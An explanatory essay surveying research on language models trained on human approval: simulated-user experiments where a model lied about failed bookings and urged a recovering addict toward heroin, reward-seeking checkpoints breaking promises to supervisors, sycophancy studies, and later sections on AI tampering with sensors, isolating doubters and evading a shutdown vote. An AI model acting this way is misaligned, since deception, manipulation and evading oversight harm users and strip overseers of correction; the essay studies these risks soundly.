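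Training on ratings can teach a model to manipulate people, at least simulated ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. They had it talk to users played by other language models, who rated its replies. After each round, they trained it to have more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

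They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- A user is tempted by something such as drugs or violence, and likes replies that encourage it.
- A user asks the model to book something, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- A user isn't sure whether to do something harmful. If they do it, they have a good experience and may rate the model's later replies more highly.
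- A user asks political questions and likes replies that agree with them.

Before the training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some conversations with undecided users. Within a few rounds of training, it was behaving harmfully in all four situations. It told a chef who had given up heroin that a small dose would help him through a visit from a food critic. It told users that their bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, much like the AI in Lang and colleagues' theory that hides failed pump repairs. It also encouraged a transplant patient's idea of skipping a dose of an essential medicine.

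In these first experiments every simulated user was gameable, meaning they could give harmful replies a good rating. That is plausible for the hidden booking error, but not for the conversations about temptation, where many real people would prefer honest advice. So Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in those conversations gameable and gave the model a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their worst impulses, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

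In one example, a man called Mateo has shouted at his assistant chef and snapped at his wife. The example has two versions, which differ only in whether Mateo is described as independent or gullible. The model praised the independent Mateo for facing up to his anger and offered to help him find its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

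Harm this selective is hard to find by sampling. If the AI misbehaved in 2% of its conversations, an auditor who read 50 at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Public tests didn't reveal the harm either. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. In the settlement, 2% would be 20 of the 1,000 residents.

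Two attempts to prevent the harm partly backfired. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, which at one point made up 75% of the data. This did little to change the model's behaviour in the conversations about temptation, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking at all. It warned one user who was worried about subtitles at a film festival that reading them could be tiring. Users might never suspect such advice, though they would eventually discover a false booking.

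### Objections to the simulated users

The experiment shows that training can lead a model to find and exploit a weakness in the people who give ratings. It doesn't show how common the weakness is, because Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would react. They argue that testing real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

One critic on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had told the model which users were gullible, so it hadn't learned to identify vulnerable users itself. Micah Carroll, who led the work with Marcus Williams, replied that the label was "a poor choice on our part" but denied that it had produced the result. He argued that telling a model someone is gullible doesn't instruct it to manipulate them, and that safety training should make it more careful with such a person. In preliminary follow-up experiments without the label,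 models still found the users whose feedback could be gamed, and learned the harmful behaviour slightly faster. The published paper includes similar tests in which half the users could be gamed this way. The model could distinguish them from the others by an arbitrary trait, by small differences in their first message or by their answer to a question, though less reliably in some tests.

He also conceded that the paper misused the word "scheming" and that a caption wrongly called one rise in a sycophancy score small. He defended the experiment as realistic because it requires only that a small minority of real users give ratings like these.

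The same critic cited an Anthropic experiment in which models tampered with their own reward in only 7 of 36,000 trials, even though the researchers had tried to encourage it. Carroll guessed that those models had trouble discovering the tactic, whereas in his own experiment the ratings gave the model more frequent signs of improvement. If he is right, the danger depends on whether small steps towards manipulation are rewarded along the way. Lying about one booking is rewarded at once, but a ten-year campaign to change what people value might earn no reward for years, so trial and error would be much less likely to produce it. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable and the model became no more harmful than it had with one or two.

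The critic also concluded that the user and the rater probably shouldn't be the same person. Williams and colleagues agree that paid raters are harder to game, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it. But it can still exploit weaknesses most people share, such as being unable to see that a booking failed.

### Judges with too little time

An earlier experiment used real people to test the step from what people observe to what they believe. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to write programs and others to answer questions about long stories. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Each problem came with 34 tests on average. Because people in a pilot study had written only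 two or three simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of the supplied tests.

After this training, the students' approval rate rose by 14 percentage points, but hardly any more of the programs were correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. On the story questions, where people had three minutes, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another.

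Many researchers cited the study as evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have determined the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never received the stories, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded convincing. When they reran the original experiment, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

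Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two versions of the story task with a newer model, full-length stories and a reward model that was given them. This time, training for approval raised accuracy from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The critique did not repeat the part of the study with human judges, and it examined the programming task only briefly. The software had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check. The LessWrong version of the critique says it would be somewhat surprising if these flaws explained most of the programming result. The rise from 31.3% to 45.7% is therefore in doubt, but nobody has refuted it.

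The original researchers reply on the same page that cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read them. Their critics answer that the researchers never mentioned either choice in the published paper. Both sides accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how often ordinary training leads a model to act on it.

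### What a model does when it believes the grader disagrees

These experiments measured what models did, but behaviour alone may not reveal a model's goal, as with Demski's bridge-building AI. Whenever good service earns a high score, a model that aims to serve its users behaves the same as one that aims for the score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. The grader here is the automated process that scores a model's work in training. Their method has three steps:

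1. They write thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, which describe a world where the grader prefers one thing and the developer prefers the opposite. For instance, the grader might like double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership likes single ones.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
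3. They give both copies the same tasks, with no mention of the preferences, and compare what they do.

If the first copy uses double quotation marks and the second uses single ones, both are following the grader. If it is the other way round, both are following the developer. A model that follows neither should behave much the same in both copies.

The documents have to describe both the grader and the users. In early trials they described only one, and a model that learned what the grader liked sometimes concluded that users must like it too. It might then follow the grader's taste to please the users. Højmark and colleagues also kept the preferences out of the instructions, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

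They applied the method to four saved copies, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly. When the documents set users against the developer without mentioning the grader, the results changed much less over the run.

In a test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool.

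| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break the promise. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

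The late checkpoint was honest 91% of the time when it believed honesty scored well, so a developer who saw only that condition might have concluded that it valued honesty. The grader in this experiment was a computer program, so the checkpoint more closely resembles an AI that wants a high recorded score than one that wants people's sincere approval.

The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and weaker or uncertain on the other two. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it failed to show that a model trained to please users favored them over the grader. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. OpenAI never released these checkpoints to users, and they had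 none of the safety training that a released model gets.

Training that rewards cheating strengthened the effect in other models. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that an outside group had trained to cheat on tests. That version's average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

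### An update that users liked

The clearest case outside the laboratory is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' ratings. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model and measured their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training, so if users gave flattery a thumbs-up, both the training reward and the trial results would rise.

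The other automated tests also mostly looked good, because none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. The only warning was that some expert testers felt uneasy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day. People noticed the problem, complained through channels that still worked, and got the model withdrawn, but subtler flattery might have lasted longer. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when ratings look good,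 and in its first statement it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Trust in flattering models

Controlled experiments give better evidence than the GPT-4o episode that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

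Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the second, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a model the researchers had adjusted to flatter, and the others to one that didn't flatter. Those who talked to the flattering model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the first experiment, which used written scenarios, at 62% and 28%.

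In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. This is direct evidence that influence can worsen people's judgement while also raising their ratings and making them want to come back. In the experiment with simulated users, the harm fell on a vulnerable minority, but Cheng and colleagues found that allowing for personality, age and attitudes to AI made almost no difference to the effect.

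The participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. The conflicts were deliberately minor. Each person had only one conversation, so the experiments can't show whether people tire of flattery or learn to discount it. The standard for good advice came mostly from American columnists and forum readers, who could also be wrong.

Models also sometimes back down when users contradict them. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told them they were wrong. The models abandoned a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials, depending on the model. The study was small and used a task that people also find hard, and it didn't test whether training on approval caused the models to back down.

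### Ratings of real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a harm they call disempowerment in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Disempowerment occurs when a conversation leads someone to believe something false, make a moral judgement that isn't really their own, or act against their own values. The researchers used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them themselves.

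Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what happened to people after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Clear signs of actual harm were rarer. There were signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and that they had acted against their values in 0.018% (about 270). The researchers consider these minimum figures, because people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

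A second sample contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for every kind of harm. When the harm had actually happened, conversations in which users adopted false beliefs still scored above average, but those in which users judged or acted against their own values scored well below it.

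The likely explanation is that people give lower ratings when they notice harm. Some users sent messages the AI had written for them, then came back to complain that the messages didn't sound like them and had damaged a relationship. Most users who had accepted a false belief kept believing it, and some thanked the AI for opening their eyes. In the settlement, residents would rate the AI low if they fell ill and blamed the water, but high if it had persuaded them that the water was clean.

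Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of honest answers, 90% of misleading answers they don't see through, and none of the misleading answers they do see through. If they see through one misleading answer in ten, 81% of misleading answers still get a thumbs-up, so training on the ratings would slightly favour them over honest ones. Training would favour honest answers only if users saw through more than one in nine.

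The contrast may partly reflect how Sharma and colleagues detected the harm. They used expressions of regret as one of their main signs that someone had acted against their own values, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. They also treated gratitude for a new insight as a sign that someone had adopted a false belief, and grateful people tend to give a thumbs-up. Someone who acted against their values without realising it probably wouldn't be counted. This fits the idea that ratings follow the harm people recognise, but it also means the data can't show that false beliefs earn better ratings than other unnoticed harms.

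The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and only some users leave them. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Typically, users asked for validation and the AI gave it, and it rarely made things up outright. The data therefore don't show an AI steering people who wanted something else. The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was new models, different users or people becoming more willing to discuss personal matters.

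### A reward model that took neither side

Users' high ratings for harmful conversations matter more if the developer's reward model also scores those conversations highly. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as one that settles a moral question for the user, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model selected the one it scored highest.

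The share of disempowering replies neither rose nor fell substantially as the preference model chose from more candidates. If the model had favoured such replies, their share would have risen. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues also calculated the results for two imaginary models, one that always chose a disempowering reply when there was one and another that always avoided them.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that any reward model built from human preferences pushes an AI towards manipulation. Users' raw ratings had suggested a stronger incentive to manipulate than the preference model showed. But the preference model didn't protect against manipulation either, so an AI that already gave disempowering replies would probably have kept giving them.

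Choosing the best of 32 is also much weaker optimisation than Gao and colleagues used, so the test wouldn't reveal a weakness that appears only under stronger optimisation. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the replies sometimes put replies with no apparent difference in different categories.

### From these models to a superintelligence

None of these studies tests whether an AI would leave the feedback channel open if it could close it. The model with simulated users could only write replies and use a booking tool, so it had no way to abolish the ratings or replace the users. A superintelligence would have several alternatives to keeping the channel.

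The studies also can't show how a superintelligence would weigh the risk of being caught. The models trained on ratings learned their tactics because training reinforced whatever worked. An AI that plans could devise a tactic that had never been rewarded, but it could also foresee being caught and decide against it. For the same reason, the percentages don't extend to more capable systems. The finding that 0.048% of conversations left people with false beliefs comes from one week of Claude use in 2025, and the trend in reward-seeking comes from four checkpoints of one model.

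Greater ability might remove some reasons to deceive. In the booking experiment the tool always failed, so the model couldn't please its users by doing the job. In the flawed story experiment the model usually couldn't know the answer, and once Chandna and colleagues gave it the full story, training made it more accurate. A superintelligence could do most jobs properly, so it would have less to gain from lying about them. But it would still have a reason to deceive people who don't want to hear the truth. The chef who wanted permission to use heroin would have disliked an honest answer from even a very capable adviser, and so would many of the people who asked an AI whether they were to blame for a quarrel.

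Researchers could measure all these failures because they had something to check the approval against, such as the booking tool's error message, a full set of program tests or a crowd's verdict on a quarrel. They could not have detected a mistake if the standard they checked against contained the same mistake.

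## Whether people inside such a world could recognise the failure

If everyone in the settlement is content and approves of the AI, anyone who calls the settlement a failure needs some standard other than approval. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly while arguing about whether a life can go badly for someone who is happy with it.

### By what standard it has failed

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version, they would enter for life and forget having chosen to. Nozick expected most people to refuse, which would suggest that they care about more than how their lives feel. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports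 that 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality when given the choice. An approval-seeking AI would have a reason to put people in such a machine, since they would probably rate the AI very highly.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people mainly want to keep the life they have. He asked students to imagine that their life so far had been in the machine and that they could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real life, 50% when they would wake up as a multi-millionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% when they would wake up in a maximum-security prison. The groups were small, and the 13% was three people out of 24. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias may explain much of the reluctance that Nozick relied on.

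Weijers tried to remove that bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55% of students thought he should choose the machine for the rest of his life. But Boris would also enjoy himself far more in the machine, so those students might value reality but value pleasure more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally enjoyable, and 73 of 81 people then chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises this survey for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland did ask them to explain their choice, though, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

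Most people seem to think that contact with reality has some value, but many would give it up for enough pleasure. By that standard, a settlement where the AI fakes good news is worse than an equally contented one where the news is true, but it could still be better than a miserable one where the AI reports honestly. De Brigard's results also suggest that residents who learned the truth might vote to keep the AI because this was the life they knew, so their vote wouldn't show that the AI had served them well.

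A case by the philosopher Shelly Kagan resembles the settlement more closely than the machine does. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they have all been deceiving him for their own gain. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it, has to say that his life was as good for him as if the love had been real. Most people disagree. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer discuss a similar comparison, between a real life and one in the machine that feels exactly the same. They argue that moral judgements distort people's answers, because only the real life contributes to the world.

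On a rival theory, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not they find out. The businessman wanted love, so the deception harmed him. A resident who wants lead-free water and wrongly believes he has it is already worse off on this theory, while on the hedonist's he is worse off only once the lead makes him ill.

### When people stop wanting what they lack

An AI could also satisfy people by changing what they want. Philosophers call a natural version of this adaptive preferences, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Jon Elster's account, this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The foreword to a later edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* points out that if people's preferences can adapt without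 limit, whatever anyone does will satisfy them. People could then not use satisfaction to decide what to do or to judge how well things had gone.

Elster objects that people don't form these preferences freely. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen raise a different objection, that deprived people underestimate how badly off they are. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had shown no anger about their conditions and hadn't thought of them as unhealthy. Nussbaum judges such lives by what people can do and be, for example whether they can live in good health, rather than by how satisfied they are.

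People can adapt their preferences well, as when someone who loses the use of their legs comes to love chess instead of football. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few writers would dismiss adapted preferences altogether. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are fully rational, and it tests a preference by the person's own appraisal of it. That test seems right for the chess player, but it is much less useful in the settlement, where the AI could have shaped the appraisal along with the preference.

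In 1986 Peter Railton proposed a standard that depends less on what people want now. Roughly, a person's good is what they would want for their actual self if they had full and vivid information about themselves and their situation and reasoned without error. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

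Railton's account implies that the lead and the businessman's false friends are bad, without appealing to anyone else's idea of a good life. Critics doubt that one person could vividly grasp every life open to them, since knowing what it is like to be a gambler may spoil their ability to appreciate being a monk. The account also has a problem if an AI has been shaping people's values, because a resident who grew up on stories about cheerful endurance might learn everything there is to know about lead and still not mind it much.

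### The case that nothing has gone wrong

Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, or only satisfied preferences, can deny that a contented settlement has failed its residents, who live comfortably and have what they want. On this view, an outsider who says they ought to want something else is overruling them, which is what critics accuse the AI of doing. The view is harder to dismiss than it sounds, because people who reject it have to say whose standard should replace the residents' own, and they disagree.

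However, it covers only the people who are content. Digital workers who suffer to keep the residents comfortable would still count against the settlement. On the version about preferences, residents must actually have what they want, so one who cares about the truth can still be worse off for believing something false.

David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that people who spend their whole lives in a computer simulation need not be wrong about most of what they believe. When someone who grew up in one says "there is a table in the kitchen", they mean the sort of table found there, which is made of bits, and there is one in the kitchen. Their world has an unexpected underlying nature, much as ordinary tables turned out to be mostly empty space. Chalmers adds that people in a simulation can make real choices and meet one another, unlike people in Nozick's machine, which runs a script.

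If Chalmers is right, an AI that moved people into a simulation wouldn't, just by doing so, deceive them about everything. His argument works best for people who have always lived in the simulation. Someone the AI moved in last night would be wrong about where they were, and about whether the person across the table was their sister. The AI could also still lie to people about particular things inside the simulation, such as whether the simulated water contained simulated lead or whether a friend had a mind.

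Even without settling all this, residents can ask whether they would object if they learned and understood what the AI had done, judging by the values they held before it began to influence them. This test is too conservative, since it would also count some real moral progress as damage. But if they would object, what the AI did at least needs justification. Residents might be unable to apply the test because the AI has hidden the facts, because they can't understand them, because their own standards have changed, or because they can't pool their doubts.

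### Hidden facts

Lead in the water is the simplest case. The residents know what lead is and don't want to drink it, so a cheap test kit that the AI hadn't tampered with would show them the problem. Until someone uses one, the AI only has to control what people see. That can be much easier than making the world good, because an image on a screen isn't subject to the constraints of a real water system. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on an essay by Paul Christiano, quotes earlier work in which Christiano made this point. For instance, an AI might corrupt a camera by secretly helping an outside attacker or by running a copy of itself on another server.

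Christiano replied that people would probably prevent such blatant tampering for a long time. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps that leave hints a weaker AI could recognise. He thought these defences would eventually fail.

People have caught humans faking figures partly by asking those who produced them. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime. Its figures affected officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's recorded crime was down 80%, but officers told interviewers that the real fall was around 40%. Clarke worried that an AI doing the same job would be harder to question. A commenter, Rohin Shah, replied that researchers can inspect an AI's internals more easily than an officer's brain, though he agreed that a single AI replacing a whole department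 would probably be harder to understand than the department was.

Facts can also stay hidden because nobody looks for them. People who have accepted a false belief have no particular reason to test it, and in the Claude data they rated the conversations that produced such beliefs higher than average.

### Facts beyond understanding

Suppose instead that the AI publishes everything. Christiano describes such a world in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning is better at achieving goals that people can easily measure than goals they can't. For example, it can learn by trial and error what persuades a voter, but not what would help the voter judge whether a candidate deserves support. In his scenario, AI systems raise profits, reported security and reported life satisfaction as they take over more of the economy and government, but these figures gradually stop reflecting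 what they were meant to measure.

In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice flaws in the measures and correct them. Later the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand that work to AI systems too, which pursue some easily measured goal of their own. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Much of the public has a vague sense that something is wrong. Educated people disagree in good faith, because they really are getting richer and the problem resembles familiar ones such as corporate lobbying.

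In the comments, Christiano says he thinks developers could probably build AI systems that don't kill people by training them to do things "that are predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable". He expects that when things have gone badly wrong, the videos will still look fine without anyone having tampered with the camera, because the facts that would reveal the problem are too complicated for people to understand. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields at all.

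The settlement's residents could be in this position if the AI rewrote their laws, banking and water management as a single system of a million interacting rules. They could read every rule and watch every meeting, but they would have to consider all the rules together to tell whether the system was slowly moving control of the waterworks out of their reach.

Several critics think people would do better than this. Shulman doubted that the in-between period would last. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control of nearly everything. Christiano largely accepted that the period could be brief, perhaps about a year, but had concentrated on it because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome. If so, a society that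 took five years to agree on what was happening would agree too late.

People usually notice when a powerful method solves the wrong problem, which is some comfort. George Dantzig, who invented a famous method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints, once used it on an early computer to plan his own diet, and promised to eat whatever it recommended. The plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. Dantzig could spot these errors because he saw each plan before eating and knew what a meal was. An AI that acts on its own, in a field its users don't understand, might never make a mistake they could recognise so easily.

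The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. In economists' models of people who hire agents that know more than they do, the agents can take advantage, but the losses are usually modest, even though the models typically assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and sees no reason to think the child would do worse with smarter ones. According to *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Christiano denied that his scenario required agents to take unusually large rewards for themselves.

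Hanson's example of a child monarch is reassuring partly because a twelve-year-old can tell whether there is bread in the market and whether the army has lost a war, and in a few years will understand taxes as well. Hanson himself lists hidden information and noisy outcomes among the things that make agents harder to manage. If the monarch could never learn what a prosperous kingdom looked like, it would be less obvious that cleverer advisers were better. Still, Hanson is right that Christiano needs to explain why AI agents would be so much worse than the ones economists have studied.

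Sam Clarke adds that people might argue for years without settling the question, because security, health, income and life satisfaction will all look excellent when AI systems are optimising those measures. Anyone who says something is wrong with the world may have only a feeling to offer in reply to people who cite them.

### Humans who serve ants

It is hard to give an example of something beyond human understanding, because readers would have to understand the example. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoids this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by putting humans in the AI's place. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs from the humans' perspective.

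In the second memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they spear an anteater near an ant colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover a large part of the land. They drop the anteaters one at a time beside the colonies and kill them immediately. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which genuinely saddens the humans, but this arrangement gives them the most satisfaction on average.

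Conitzer doesn't tell the story from the ants' side, but it is easy to infer. An anteater appears, and the humans arrive very quickly and kill it. If the ants could rate the humans, they might give them a 10, perhaps a higher score than they would give humans who had quietly removed every anteater years ago. Conitzer thinks the ants would prefer to have no humans around if they understood what was happening. But they have no concept of a farm, so nobody could explain it to them, even afterwards.

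In the sixth memoir, which is kinder, the humans protect the ants from disease and meteorites and have spread across the galaxy to do it better, but they treat the ant hill as sacred and never change it. The ants are safe but don't know that other planets exist. Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to live on some of them, even in slightly different hills. If this counts as a failure, it consists only of good things that never happened, and the ants could not recognise what they had missed.

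The humans in the last memoir try something like Railton's standard. A council works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council's members disagree about the method and stopped asking the ants long ago. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants who could understand relativity would no longer be much like ants. A superintelligence that tried to work out what fully informed people would approve of might face the same difficulty, even if it were sincere.

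Conitzer concedes that the comparison may exaggerate the gap. With language, culture and some help from AI, people might learn to follow almost anything that matters, though he sees no reason to be confident that they would and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what they can understand. People also have an advantage over the ants, because they have the idea of a farm and of a firefighter who starts fires. A resident could wonder whether the AI lets pumps break down so that everyone can watch it mend them, and could count the breakdowns. People can often describe the kind of trick they are worried about even when they can't follow the details.

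### Changed standards

A resident may know exactly how much lead is in the water and what it does, and no longer care. Wei Dai, another of Christiano's commenters, suggests the most extreme version of this, in which AI-powered persuasion could leave all humans effectively insane. Gradual change would be harder to spot. If each generation's standard of good health were slightly lower than its parents', people might never notice a decline.

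Something like this may have happened before. Clarke cites the argument that farming made life worse for thousands of years, because early farmers had a poorer diet, harder labour and more disease than the foragers before them. Historians still debate this. If it is true, almost nobody who lived through the change could have known, since it took many generations and the later farmers had never experienced foraging. They couldn't easily have gone back either, because there were too many of them to feed by foraging and they had lost the skills.

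Old records might help people recognise the failure. Suppose a resident who now lets her children drink water with lead in it finds a diary from ten years ago in which she wrote that she never would. She can tell that her standards have changed, but not whether they have got worse, because people who outgrow a prejudice also find their old diaries embarrassing. She would need to find out why she changed her mind, and the AI may have been involved in every conversation that changed it.

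The women in Nussbaum's example changed their view after the government programme gave them information about nutrition and sanitation, and they began to demand clean water and electricity. That information came from outside the conditions they had adapted to. If one superintelligence influenced everyone, the residents would have no such outside source, unless some people had avoided its influence or an older generation still remembered something different.

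### Doubts that people keep to themselves

People might also notice the failure individually without learning that others have noticed it too. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 residents privately doubt that all is well, but each believes that the other 999 are content. Each doubter says in public that things are fine, which makes the other doubters a little surer that they are alone.

A secret ballot removes the embarrassment, but a doubter may still think that if 999 neighbours see nothing wrong, she is probably mistaken, and vote to keep the AI. The shutdown vote then fails by a wide margin, which everyone takes as further proof that nothing is wrong. The AI could also keep doubt from spreading without forbidding anyone to speak, by introducing people mainly to neighbours who agree with them or recommending a doctor to anyone who seems anxious.

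Clarke describes other ways of keeping complaints apart. An AI police service that wanted few complaints could offer better protection to people who didn't file any. A more general system could divide the public's attention among many issues or undermine the leaders of an opposition. Misinformation could work without convincing anyone if it scattered the attention of people trying to understand the problem.

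Even shared knowledge of the failure may not be enough to stop it. Clarke compares the situation with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars of the early nineteenth century, so each Māori tribe had good reason to buy them from the British, often with land, but collectively the tribes lost most of their influence over the country. A chief who saw where this was leading couldn't have stopped it by refusing to trade. Christiano similarly expects that states that try to slow down AI would fall behind the others economically and militarily.

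### How much contentment proves

A resident could use probability theory to estimate how likely her world is to be a good one. Suppose she initially considers a good world and a proxy-satisfying one equally likely. She assumes a 95% chance that everyone would seem content in a good world, and a 99% chance in a proxy-satisfying world, because the AI there works harder at contentment than at anything else.

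She looks around, and everyone seems content. The chance that her world is good is now

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%.

She has learned almost nothing, because contentment was nearly certain either way. What she needs is an observation that is much more likely in one world than in the other. Suppose an independent inspection would pass a good world 90% of the time and a proxy-satisfying one 30% of the time. If her world passes, the chance that it is good becomes

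(0.95 × 0.9) / (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3), or about 74%.

The result depends on keeping the AI away from the inspection:

| What she observes | Chance that her world is good |
|---|---|
| Everyone is content | 49% |
| Contentment, and the world passes an independent inspection | 74% |
| Contentment, and it fails that inspection | 12% |
| Contentment, and it passes an inspection that a bad AI rigs half the time | 59% |
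| Contentment, and it passes an inspection that a bad AI always rigs | 49% |

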